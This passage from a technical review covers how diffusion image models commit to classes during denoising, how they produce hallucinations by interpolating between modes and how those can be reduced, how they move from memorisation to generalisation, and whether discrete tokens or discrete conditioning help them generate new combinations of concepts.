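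The order in which classes separate during denoising follows mostly from simple properties of the pictures. A calculation using only each class's average picture and the covariance of its pixels predicted when pairs of classes would separate, with a correlation of 0.89. The order is therefore weak evidence that the model has a higher-level code for "animal", separate from its codes for "cat" and "deer".

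Classes also differ in frequency. If one peak holds 75% of the probability, the single hump drifts towards it as the noise falls, and the rarer peak appears later as a second hump. EDM drew too many horses and too few birds, which explained nearly all of its departures from the data. When Khilar reweighted the real photographs to match EDM's proportions, the model agreed with them about as closely as two halves of the real data agree with each other. An older model, DDPM, committed about 20% too late even after this correction.

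### Features that outlast the class

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, studied commitment by adding noise to photographs and then removing it. They used a model trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and did not specify which class it should draw. With little noise, only details such as a leopard's eyes changed. At about half of the full noising time, the class suddenly changed too. Beyond that point, the model drew a different subject but often kept features of the original. A leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, or a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots.

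To measure this, the researchers passed 10,000 original and regenerated pictures through an image classifier and compared their activations at each layer. Similarity dropped sharply around the class change in the final outputs, but declined smoothly in the early layers, which respond to local patterns. After the class change, the early layers' activations were the most similar. This measure can't distinguish an ear that the model reuses as a part from edges and colours that stay in place.

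The researchers explain the pattern with artificial data generated in a tree structure. A class produces a few large features, each large feature produces smaller ones, and each step has several alternative rules, much as a head can have different kinds of ears. They calculated exactly what an ideal denoiser would do with these data. In a deep tree, the probability of recovering the class drops suddenly at a critical noise level, while the probability of recovering the smallest features changes smoothly. Favero (2025) reports in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* that experiments on images and language confirmed the predicted transition.

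A simple rule of "coarse before fine" is therefore incomplete. If a feature survives more noise than the class does, the sampler can fix that feature before it fixes the class. Khilar's experiment could not have detected this because it measured only classes and groups of classes. The two-peak example doesn't capture it either, because it explains only a single choice, and Sclocchi and colleagues show that mixtures of bell curves cannot reproduce the survival of small features.

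### Discrete concepts in a hierarchy

If pictures do have a layered structure, can a model discover its discrete concepts from pictures alone? In 2024 Kong, Chen and colleagues, in *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*, proved that this is possible under certain conditions. They write a picture as

x = g(d, c),

where d is a list of discrete concepts, such as the kind of eyes a dog has, and c contains continuous properties such as size and lighting. Higher-level concepts explain why the discrete ones occur together. For example, a dog's breed explains why certain eyes go with certain fur.

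The main condition is that different concepts or properties never produce the same picture. The pictures that differ only in their continuous properties form a connected sheet, and each discrete state has its own sheet. Because the sheets never touch, an ideal learner can work out the discrete state from the picture. To separate the individual concepts, the proof also requires that the part of the picture affected by one concept never lies entirely inside the part affected by another. The parts of a face may satisfy this, but the colour and shape of a cube may not, because they largely affect the same pixels. The hierarchy can also be recovered if further conditions hold, mainly that each higher-level concept has enough connections of its own.

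Kong and colleagues suggest that a diffusion model works with high-level concepts at high noise and lower-level ones as the noise falls. They illustrated this by adding words to a prompt for a cartoon tree at different steps of generation. The model drew a dog only if "dog" was in the prompt from step 0, but adding "wide eyes" still worked at step 5, so the researchers placed "dog" higher in the hierarchy.

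Layout could also explain the example. Tinaz and colleagues found that layout is hard to change after the early steps, and a dog needs space in it, whereas wider eyes fit into an existing face. A leopard's ears also survive past the point where the class changes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only high-level concepts remain at high noise. Kong and colleagues state that their conditions give no guarantee for diffusion models.

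### Borrowing a part from a similar scene

The same line of work led to a theory of how models combine concepts in new ways. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has seen peacocks, rice, and chickens eating rice, but never a peacock eating rice. Peacocks and chickens both have beaks, so if the model represents the beak separately, it can generate a peacock eating rice by reusing what it learned about beaks and rice and taking the colourful tail from other pictures of peacocks.

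In their theory, each lower-level concept depends on a few higher-level concepts, called its parents. Under this theory, a model can generate a new combination if, for every lower-level concept, some training combination covered all the values that its parents can take in the new combination. Different training combinations can cover different concepts, so the chicken can cover the beak and rice while the peacock covers the tail.

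This condition is easier to meet when a feature has fewer parents. If the colour of an animal's fur depends only on the colour word in the prompt, one blue animal of any kind is enough to learn blue fur, and the model should be able to generate a blue panda. If fur colour depends on both the colour word and the species, the model also needs relevant examples of blue pandas. The theory explains how a model could recolour lizards but not pandas, although nobody has measured these dependencies in Stable Diffusion.

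Kong and colleagues built two of these ideas into HierDiff, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It follows the whole prompt at high noise and gradually switches to three detailed descriptions as the noise falls. A training penalty discourages the descriptions from attending to the same parts of the picture. On DPG-Bench, a test with long prompts about several objects, HierDiff scored 79.3, compared with 63.2 for the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 74.9 for ELLA, another improved version of that model.

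Little of this gain seems to come from the hierarchy. Removing both the penalty and the switch between descriptions lowered the score for relations only from 86.8 to 86.3, and the score for objects from 85.2 to 85.0. Both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. HierDiff also had a stronger text encoder and different training data than the original model, and these probably account for much of the improvement.

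### Where a smooth network blends two peaks

As the noise falls, the ideal denoiser's slope between the two peaks grows without limit, which a trained network cannot match. At σ = 0.1 the ideal slope is 100. If a network's slope is only 10, it returns 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 for a sample at x = 0.05, a value that never occurs in the data. The ideal denoiser returns 0.9999 for the same sample.

Training hardly corrects this error. At σ = 0.1, the middle lies ten standard deviations from both peaks, so training examples almost never fall there. During generation, however, a few samples are still in the middle when the noise drops to this level, because the middle is less empty at higher noise levels. More denoising steps give these samples more chances to leave.

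*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) reports such blends in trained models. A "mode" is a peak, and the paper defines a hallucination as a picture that could never have come from the distribution behind the training data. The researchers trained a model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow peaks at 1, 2 and 3, then generated 100 million samples. Some samples lay between neighbouring peaks, where there was no training data. These became rarer with more training data or more denoising steps. Moving the third peak from 3 to 4 also made samples between the second and third peaks much rarer.

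With 25 peaks on a square grid, the model generated samples in the gaps only between nearest neighbours. When the exact score replaced the network and the sampling procedure stayed the same, these blends disappeared. This is the strongest evidence that what the network had learned caused them.

The researchers then used training pictures with three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon. Each column contained its shape half the time and was otherwise empty, so no training picture had two of the same shape. About 5% of the generated pictures did have a repeated shape, and some had two complete squares. Averaging the pixels of two pictures would have given faint squares instead, so the researchers looked for the blend in the network's activations. On a two-dimensional map of its narrowest layer, pictures with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those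 with one at the bottom. Such maps distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with the exact score.

A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands also generated some hands with missing fingers and some with six to eight fingers. Aithal and colleagues attribute these errors to interpolation too, but they couldn't repeat the decisive test because nobody knows the exact score for hands. A network that rendered each finger correctly without tracking the whole hand would also produce these errors.

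Blended samples can often be detected during generation. At each step, the network's output implies an estimate of the finished picture. This estimate settles for ordinary samples but keeps changing for samples in the steep region between peaks. Aithal and colleagues discarded the samples whose estimates varied most, which removed 95% of the hallucinations and kept 98% of the valid samples in the test with three peaks. For the shapes, both figures were 95%. For hands, they were 80% and 81%, based on 128 manually labelled pictures, so the filter would discard about 32 of the 40 faulty hands and 17 of the 88 good ones.

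### Guiding samples out of the gap

Filtering wastes the work of generating the pictures it rejects. Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, instead try to prevent blends during generation. At every step, a classifier finds the most probable class c* for the noisy picture, and the sampler adds a push towards it:

s′(x) = s(x) + λ·∇ log p(c* | x),

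where λ sets the strength. In the two-peak example, this would push a sample at 0.05 towards +1. The method chooses the class again at each step, whereas ordinary classifier guidance fixes it at the start and may drag a sample across the gap.

The table shows how much each method reduced hallucinations when the sampler took 25 steps. Each picture in the "single shapes" dataset contains only one kind of shape, and "mixed shapes" is the dataset from Aithal and colleagues. Filtering discards the 10% of samples with the most variable estimates.

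| Pictures | Filtering | Classifier guidance | Dynamic Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single shapes | 11.6% | 11.1% | 74.2% |
| Mixed shapes | 17.6% | −1.9% | 73.0% |
| Hands | 9.2% | 17.8% | 45.1% |

Filtering did far worse here than in the original study. This might be partly because sampling took only 25 steps, which left fewer estimates to compare. The detection signal may therefore depend on a sampler that takes many steps.

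The choice of classes determines which blends the method suppresses. Triaridis and colleagues argue that a skin tone between two training examples is welcome, while a finger halfway between two positions may give an impossible hand. On single shapes, they found that guidance steepened the score along a direction that changed the kind of shape, but not along one that changed its position. For hands, however, the only classes were the left and right hand seen from the front or back. Guidance also reduced errors that weren't blends of these four classes, such as five fingers without a thumb, so it must do something besides suppressing blends.

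In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026), Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues report that Dynamic Guidance made the pictures too uniform in their tests, whereas Triaridis and colleagues had found little loss of variety on ImageNet. Bhosale's group instead changed the training objective to favour a steeper score everywhere, and reduced hallucinations by up to about 25%. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes another way to sharpen the score between peaks.

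Bhosale and colleagues also tested the proposed cause directly. On data with three peaks, penalising large weights or training on less data made the learned score smoother and produced more hallucinations. On images of hands, the error in the score accounted for 44% of the variation in hallucinations, so other causes may also contribute.

### From copying to new pictures

So far the peaks have stood for concepts, but a peak can also stand for a single training picture. The exact score for a finite training set leads the sampler back to one of the training pictures, so a model that learned this score would only make copies. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, studied how models stop copying as the training set grows.

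They compare diffusion models with associative memories, networks that store patterns as low points in an energy landscape and recall a pattern by moving downhill. For training pictures ξ₁ to ξ_K and noise of variance σ², the energy is

E(x) = −2σ²·log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − ξᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

With two pictures at −1 and +1, the landscape has two low points when σ is below 1. When σ is above 1, the only low point is at 0, which matches neither picture. Researchers call a low point that matches no stored pattern a spurious state. As the noise goes to zero, the formula leaves low points only at the training pictures, so spurious states in finished pictures must come from differences between the network and the formula.

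To find them, Pham and colleagues trained models on 38 different amounts of data for each of four collections, and generated four times as many pictures as each training set contained. They sorted the results by looking for near-duplicates:

- A memorised picture has a near-duplicate in the training set.
- A spurious picture has one among the generated pictures but none in the training set.
- A generalised picture has no near-duplicate in either.

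Models trained on little data produced almost only memorised pictures, and models trained on a lot of data produced almost only generalised ones. Spurious pictures were most common in between. One was a shirt with a single sleeve, which the model generated repeatedly although the training shirts had two sleeves or none. When the researchers added noise to finished pictures, the sampler could recover memorised pictures from the most noise, spurious ones from somewhat less, and generalised ones from hardly any. The one-sleeved shirt is therefore a stable pattern in the model rather than a chance error.

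The single sleeve looks like a blend, but Pham and colleagues don't claim that spurious states are always mixtures of training pictures. Their evidence from Stable Diffusion is weak, because they picked the examples by hand and judged them by the shape of the energy landscape. In one example, the model kept drawing a room that resembled a training picture but had a different rug and curtains.

Spurious states appear just as models begin to generalise, but Pham (2026) writes in a later thesis, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, that "we do not prove that they cause it". Both could result from the growing number of pictures that a network of fixed size has to store. In the thesis, larger networks made the transition to generalisation later, as expected under this explanation. Pham also extends the account to diffusion language models. As their training sets grew, these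 models became worse at restoring damaged training sentences and better at restoring unseen ones, until they did both equally well.

### Useful smoothing and harmful smoothing

The one-sleeved shirt could be a mistake or a new design, and the same mathematics applies to both. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, shows in simple cases that smoothing the score for a finite training set makes the sampler generate samples between the training examples, along the line or curve they lie on. Chen proposes this as a source of the models' creativity. In experiments from *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026), an ordinary model copied training pictures in 128 of 1,000 samples, while versions with a smoothed score did so in 4 to 11. That measure shows only that the new pictures lie between several training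 pictures, which would also be true of an invalid hybrid.

Smoothing can create new examples of two concepts without mixing them if the gaps within each concept are much smaller than the distance between the concepts. For example, if examples of each concept lie 0.1 apart and the two concepts lie 2 apart, smoothing over a distance of 0.2 fills the gaps within each concept but not the gap between them. More training data narrows the gaps within a concept but not those between concepts, so a model with plenty of data can still generate new examples with a sharper score. Smoothing may mix concepts in images of hands, because moving one finger can change fewer pixels than changing the skin tone of the whole hand.

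To distinguish smoothing from recombination, researchers could compare two equally wide gaps in a training set, one where valid pictures were removed and one where no valid pictures exist. Smoothing alone should fill both about equally. If a model filled mainly the first, it must have used something it learned from the rest of the data, such as a reusable part. The shapes experiment had only the second kind of gap. A picture with two squares broke the rule of that training set, but it could have been a correct output in a test of counting.

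The other test varies only the smoothness of the score and counts copies, valid new pictures and invalid pictures separately. Bhosale and colleagues point out that a method that reduces hallucinations must produce more copies, more valid new pictures, or both. They built two collections of pictures, one of playing cards and one of chess positions, in which a program can check whether a picture is valid. The chess collection has 190,000 pictures out of at least 10⁴⁴ possible positions, so a model that has learned the rules could produce an almost unlimited number of valid boards it has never seen.

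## Models that are given discrete codes by design

Denoising can turn a continuous code into distinct outcomes, and Liang and colleagues found almost categorical position codes in a network not designed to have them. Some developers build discrete codes into their models. Researchers can then make one part of the system discrete, keep the rest the same, and test whether the model gets better or worse at drawing new combinations.

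### Rounding a vector to the nearest entry

The usual method is vector quantisation. The autoencoder has a codebook, which is a learned list of vectors e₁ to e_K. For each position in the grid, the encoder outputs a vector z, and the model replaces it with the closest entry:

z → e_k, where k is the value of j that minimises ‖z − eⱼ‖.

The compressed image is then a grid of whole numbers, one index k per position. These indices are the picture's tokens.

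Suppose the codebook has two entries, (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for yellow. The encoder outputs (0.9, 0.1) for a red patch and (0.6, 0.4) for a reddish orange one. The squared distance from the reddish orange patch to the red entry is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, and to the yellow entry it is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. Both patches therefore become (1, 0), and the decoder can give them different colours only if their neighbouring tokens differ.

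This is the plainest form of aliasing. The codes are identical, so no decoder can tell them apart, whereas a good decoder may still separate codes that only overlap. The boundary is also arbitrary. The two oranges are only 0.28 apart and get different entries, while the red and the reddish orange are 0.42 apart and share one. But rounding does remove noise. An error that moves (1, 0) by less than 0.7 in any direction disappears at the next rounding.

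Rounding complicates training because a small change in z usually leaves the chosen entry the same, which gives the encoder no gradient to follow. Wu, Lee and Ahn (2024), in *Neural Language of Thought Models*, set out the standard loss, which has three terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖sg[z] − e_k‖² + β·‖z − sg[e_k]‖².

Here x is the picture, x̂ is the reconstruction, β is a chosen weight, and sg marks a quantity that training treats as fixed. The first term improves the reconstruction, the second moves the entry towards the encoder's output, and the third keeps the encoder's output near the entry. For the first term, training copies the gradient at e_k to z, as if z had not been rounded.

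A token of this kind represents a patch of the image. A red cube is represented by several tokens, and none of them has to represent "red" or "cube". Quantisation makes the code discrete, but it doesn't by itself factorise the code into concepts such as colour and shape.

### Three places for discreteness

The autoencoder that produces the tokens is called the tokenizer. The survey *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026) describes a trade-off between discrete tokens, which are compact and have explicit probabilities but introduce rounding errors, and continuous tokens, which are smoother and easier to edit but harder to sample.

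Each entry in a discrete tokenizer's codebook is also a vector, so a diffusion model can work with the vectors instead of predicting discrete tokens. A generator that predicts the entries' indices has a categorical objective, with a loss of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. If it gives 0.7 to the correct token and 0.3 to another, the loss is 0.36, whether the other token represents a nearly identical shade or a completely different colour. A squared error between their vectors would be small in the first case and large in the second. A categorical objective therefore gives the network no direct information about which tokens are alike.

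Conditioning is the third place where a model can be given discrete codes. A model can receive a colour as three numbers or as the word "red", regardless of its tokenizer and objective.

### Changing one part at a time

In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues compared four designs that differ by roughly one step each.

| Model | Fills in hidden parts of the picture | Predicts | Training loss |
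|---|---|---|---|
| MaskGIT | Yes | Token indices | Categorical |
| GIVT | Yes | Continuous vectors | Likelihood under a mixture of bell curves |
| MAR | Yes | Continuous vectors | Diffusion |
| DiT | No | Continuous vectors | Diffusion |

Most of their tests used the coloured shapes of Okawa and colleagues, with the same four training combinations, 1,500 pictures of each, and the same measure of distance from the training set. They used classifiers to check every factor.

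By the end of training, DiT generalised about equally well with a quantising tokenizer and with a continuous one, although with the quantising one it improved more abruptly and was more sensitive to the learning rate. In the image experiments, DiT received the vectors from before the rounding step, so the results show that training a tokenizer to quantise does little harm to generalisation, but they don't test the rounding itself. The video experiments come closer to testing it, because DiT received a learned vector for each token index and still generalised.

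Hiding parts of the picture also made little difference, since MAR did well. The large improvement came between MaskGIT and GIVT, when the model switched from indices to continuous vectors, and the gain from GIVT to MAR was smaller. The researchers also trained two autoregressive models, which predict the patches one after another in a fixed order. The table shows the percentage of pictures with every factor correct.

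| Model | Prediction | Familiar | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | Continuous | 97.3 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| MaskGIT | Discrete | 85.6 | 52.4 | 0.7 |
| Autoregressive | Continuous | 90.2 | 64.1 | 46.9 |
| Autoregressive | Discrete | 86.7 | 38.5 | 6.2 |

Comparing the two autoregressive models is more informative, because they were almost equally accurate on familiar combinations. The continuous model still failed more than half the time at distance 2, so a continuous objective does not guarantee success.

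Farid and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for MaskGIT's failure. It failed at distance 2 with every learning rate, depth, batch size and training length they tried. MaskGIT normally fills in the tokens it predicts with the highest probability first, which might commit it early to a familiar combination, but filling them in at random lowered its average accuracy on new combinations from 39.5% to 28.8%. In the image experiments, MaskGIT used rounded tokens and the continuous models used unrounded vectors, so switching from MaskGIT to the continuous models changed the data as well as the loss. Rounding is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because DiT succeeded with token vectors on videos.

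The gap also appeared when each factor had more values. An experiment on Shapes3D used ten colours, three shapes and eight sizes, and divided each factor's values into a common group and a rare group. No training image combined rare values of two or more factors. DiT scored 100% on every kind of combination. MaskGIT scored 94% to 97% on the kinds seen in training, 59% to 79% when two values were rare, and 30% when all three were rare, as in a large purple sphere.

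Evidence from real pictures is weaker. The researchers tested the most distant combination of gender, smile and hair colour in celebrity photographs by checking whether each generated face was most similar to real faces with the same attributes. It was for 27 of 100 pictures from DiT and 21 of 100 from MaskGIT, a difference that could easily be chance. In a test on videos from a car's camera, the models had to generate right turns by day and left turns by night after training on the other combinations. The continuous model's videos most resembled real ones of the requested kind 47% and 43% of the time, compared with 18% and 14% for the discrete model. But the discrete model's videos were much less realistic even for familiar combinations, so their lower general quality may explain part of this gap.

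### Rounded and missing labels

Farid's group then kept DiT but made its conditioning less informative. Replacing exact factor values with two-valued labels made the model fail on some new combinations. Leaving out each factor's label 10% of the time hurt performance more, and doing both hurt it most. In a typical error, the model generated a large red triangle instead of a large blue one. Park and colleagues had produced the same confusion by removing the word "red" from captions.

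Captions had a similar effect. When CLIP text embeddings replaced the explicit factor values, DiT's accuracy at distance 2 fell from 96.9% to 48.4%. When some captions omitted a factor, it fell to 1.6%. Rounding can't account for all of the first drop, because accuracy on familiar combinations also fell, from 97.3% to 74.2%, so the model had trouble using captions even for combinations it had seen. Accuracy on familiar combinations was 76.6% when factors were omitted, so the second drop is better evidence of a problem with recombination. If a caption doesn't mention colour, the model has to infer it from the shape and size, and so learns the associations that a new combination breaks.

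### A continuous objective inside a discrete model

To repair MaskGIT, the researchers added a second training task that concerns its activations. At chosen layers, a small network receives the activations for one part of the picture and predicts those for another part. The task comes from a method called JEPA, short for joint embedding predictive architecture. The total loss is

L = L_tokens + λ·L_JEPA,

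where L_JEPA is a squared error between continuous vectors and λ was 0.6. MaskGIT still predicts discrete tokens, but its intermediate layers now also learn from a continuous target.

This clearly improved its accuracy on new combinations, though not to DiT's level. On rendered videos, the result at distance 2 ranged from 26% to 56%, depending on which layers had the extra task.

The added task also made the network's neurons more specialised. The researchers identified the neurons most important for colour and for shape and switched off each group in turn. In the repaired model, removing the colour neurons lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points on combinations that differed in colour and by 5 on those that differed in shape. Removing the shape neurons lowered it by 41 points for shape and 6 for colour. In the ordinary MaskGIT, all four drops were between 14 and 18 points. A model with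 discrete outputs can therefore develop fairly separate sets of neurons for each factor, but the categorical objective alone did not produce them here.

### Recombining tokens outside the network

MaskGIT had to combine the factors inside the network. Stirling, Willcocks and colleagues (2026) found in *Controllable Image Generation with Composed Parallel Token Prediction* that models of this type can do very well when the sampler combines the factors. They took the product rule that underlies score addition and applied it directly to token probabilities. At every step, they again ran the model once without a condition and once for each condition.

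When three object positions were specified, 5.0% of the model's pictures contained an error, compared with 68.6% for the diffusion version by Liu and colleagues. When three facial attributes were specified, the error rates were 0.8% and 31.1%. The model also generated scenes with six to eight objects, although no training scene had more than five.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discreteness, because the two systems differ in architecture and training, and the results for the diffusion version come from the earlier study. Of these tests, only the scenes with extra objects required new combinations, and Stirling and colleagues showed only sample pictures for those. Like adding scores, the method struggled when the conditions didn't control separate regions. With three spatial relations between objects, 85.7% of the pictures were wrong. Still, the results show that predicting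 discrete tokens doesn't prevent a system from recombining conditions.

### A discrete description of the whole picture

Captions omit most of what a picture shows, and the rounded labels in Farid's tests kept only two values per factor. In *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models*, Lavoie, Noukhovitch and Courville (2025) instead conditioned a diffusion model on what they call a Discrete Latent Code, a long list of discrete tokens computed from the picture itself.

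They start with DINOv2, which turns a picture into a vector h. For each of L positions in the code, a learned matrix Wᵢ converts h into V numbers, and a softmax turns these into probabilities:

Sᵢ = softmax(h·Wᵢ / τ),

where a lower temperature τ makes the probabilities sharper. A list of probabilities that sum to one is a point on a geometric figure called a simplex, so each Sᵢ is called a simplicial embedding. The researchers train the encoder with these smooth probabilities. Afterwards, they keep only the most probable entry at each position, which gives the tokens T₁ to T_L. There is no codebook lookup during training, so the copied gradient isn't needed.

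The main version has 512 tokens with 256 possible values each, or 512 × 8 = 4,096 bits, whereas three two-valued labels contain 3 bits. Each token depends on the whole picture and doesn't belong to a particular patch.

The generator is a DiT that works on ordinary continuous latents. Each token has a learned vector E(Tᵢ), and the generator receives their average in place of a class label:

c = (1/L)·Σᵢ E(Tᵢ).

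The code is discrete, but the generator receives a continuous vector that is linearly factorised over the tokens by construction. This does not guarantee that any token stands for a concept such as "red".

To generate a new picture, a second model produces a list of tokens, and DiT then draws the picture from them. Lavoie and colleagues motivate this division with a toy example in which they trained small diffusion models on points arranged in a grid of up to 900 clusters. Without conditioning, the fit got worse as the number of clusters grew, but it stayed good when the model was given the cluster's index, since denoising no longer involved choosing between many clusters.

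FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and a lower score means a closer match. On ImageNet, the two-stage system scored 2.00 without guidance, compared with 9.62 for the same DiT design conditioned on class labels. With guidance, the two-stage system scored 1.59 and the label-conditioned DiT scored 2.27. The best label-conditioned model in the comparison, REPA, scored 1.42.

The researchers found where the benefit comes from by training one DiT on the discrete code and another on DINOv2's continuous vector, then supplying codes either from real pictures or from a separate model trained to generate them.

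| Conditioning | FID, codes from real pictures | FID, generated codes |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous vector | 2.12 | 37.90 |
| Discrete code | 4.09 | 4.21 |

The continuous vector was better when the codes came from real pictures. But the second model couldn't produce realistic new vectors, while new token lists were almost as good as real ones. The discrete code's advantage in this test is that it is easier to generate, and other methods can achieve this too. RCG, which passes continuous vectors through a random network, scored 4.89, although a linear readout could no longer recover the picture's class from the network's output.

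### Mixing the tokens of two pictures

Lavoie's group also tested whether the codes could be recombined. They mixed the codes of two pictures by choosing each token at random from one or the other. When the pictures showed a plate of carbonara and a komondor, a dog with a coat of long cords, the generator produced dogs with fur like pasta. For the continuous codes, they averaged the two vectors. Averaging the DINOv2 vectors gave reasonable but repetitive pictures, and RCG mostly produced pasta.

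The Vendi score measures variety by estimating how many distinct pictures a collection effectively contains. Over ten random pairs, it averaged 13.2 for the discrete code, 9.6 for DINOv2 and 4.2 for RCG.

This comparison is biased towards the tokens. Each random mixture of tokens gives the generator a different conditioning vector, while averaging gives it the same vector every time. By the formula for c, the mixtures scatter around the average of the two pictures' conditioning vectors, so some of the extra variety comes from the random choices. The researchers could have mixed the continuous vectors at random too, by taking each number from one picture or the other. The score also doesn't measure whether each picture combines the two subjects, so a collection with some plain dogs and some plain pasta could score higher than one in which every picture combined them.

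In another demonstration, the researchers fine-tuned a language model on nine million captioned pictures to turn a prompt into a code. From such a code, the generator, trained only on ImageNet, drew a teapot on a mountain. A search of ImageNet found no similar picture. The combination was new to the generator but may not have been new to the language model or the encoder. The researchers reported no success rate.

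### Codes for objects and their properties

Wu and colleagues designed a system in which each token is meant to stand for one property of one object, whereas patch tokens and the tokens of a Discrete Latent Code have no defined meaning. The system is named after the philosophical hypothesis that people think in a structured, language-like code.

The encoder first divides the picture among several vectors called slots, which compete for each part of the picture so that each slot tends to represent one object. The system then cuts every slot into blocks and rounds each block to the nearest entry in that block's codebook. All the slots share these codebooks, which encourages a given block to represent the same property, such as colour, in every object. Because each property code belongs to a particular slot, the representation also records which colour goes with which shape.

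If the system rounded whole slots instead of separate blocks, the code would still be discrete but conjunctive, with one codebook entry for each combination of properties. Five colours and five shapes would then need 25 entries rather than 10.

The researchers tested the difference by varying the number of blocks. They used scenes of coloured shapes in which exactly one object had a property that no other object shared, and checked 128 generated pictures for each number of blocks. With one block per object, none of the pictures followed this rule, so discreteness alone was not enough. With two blocks, 2% did, and with four or eight, about 75% did. With more than eight, accuracy fell to 55%, perhaps because the model that generates the codes was too small for longer lists.

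In rendered scenes, changing one block recoloured a single object without changing its shape or position. Changing another block altered position and size together, probably because closer objects look larger. Wu and colleagues consider it a limitation that their system rounds everything, including naturally continuous properties such as position and pose.

The tests on new combinations measured recognition, not generation. A classifier answered a question about the properties in a scene, using codes from an encoder that had seen all the combinations. On combinations new to the classifier, it scored 71.2% with the discrete property codes, 70.1% with similarly structured continuous codes from SysBinder, and about 20% with patch codes. Nearly all of the improvement over patch codes therefore came from dividing the scene into objects and properties, and rounding the codes to discrete values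 added very little.

Rounding did help in a task with unfamiliar colours and shapes, where the classifier had to find the object that differed from the rest. It scored 99.1% with the discrete codes and 67.6% with SysBinder's unrounded ones. Fixed entries may make comparison easier, since two objects of the same colour can have exactly the same vector. But the classifier scored only 46.8% when it received the entries' index numbers, the most symbol-like version of the code, instead of their vectors. Several entries can stand for the same colour, and the classifier can match them by their vectors but not by their index numbers.

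### Where the studies disagree, and how to test it

Farid's results favour continuous prediction and Lavoie's favour discrete conditioning, but the successful image generator in both studies was a DiT that predicts continuous vectors. The discrete code in Lavoie's system replaces the class label, not the image latents.

Their findings about conditioning are also compatible. Farid and colleagues made labels discrete by discarding information, and the damage was greatest when the labels left out whole factors. A 4,096-bit code computed from the image omits much less. The amount of information in the conditioning may matter more than whether it is discrete.

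A real conflict could arise in the model that generates the code, which predicts tokens with a discrete objective. If such objectives generally hinder recombination, this model should have trouble generating codes for new combinations. The mixing test didn't involve this model because it took the tokens from two real pictures. The teapot on the mountain did require a model that generates codes, but a few sample pictures can't show how often it succeeds. The kind of token may also matter, since MaskGIT predicts tokens for patches, and a model that predicts one token for "red" and another for "cube" might recombine them more easily.

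The studies also defined success differently. Farid's group requested combinations with a known correct answer and counted the pictures that matched. Lavoie's group blended pictures without specifying which features should come from which, and measured how much the results varied.

A fair experiment would use scenes with two objects and known factors, such as those in MOSAIC, and withhold the same combinations from every component, including the image encoder. One encoder with simplicial embeddings could supply both kinds of conditioning. For the discrete version, the researchers would use the most probable token at each position, and for the continuous version, the average of all the token vectors weighted by their probabilities:

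c = (1/L)·Σᵢ Σᵥ Sᵢ(v)·E(v).

The two kinds of conditioning would differ only in rounding. The researchers would give each kind to two generators of equal size. One would predict token indices and the other would predict the codebook vectors for the same tokens, so both would learn from equally rounded pictures.

To request a specific combination, the researchers would also train a small network to turn a list of factor values into a code, using only the training combinations. Classifiers would check that each picture had the right values on the right objects, and they would measure variety only among the correct pictures. If discrete conditioning helps recombination, the rounded code should do better than the other code with both generators. If discrete prediction is the obstacle, the generator that predicts indices should do worse than the other generator with both codes, and the small network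 should make more errors when it outputs tokens than when it outputs probabilities.
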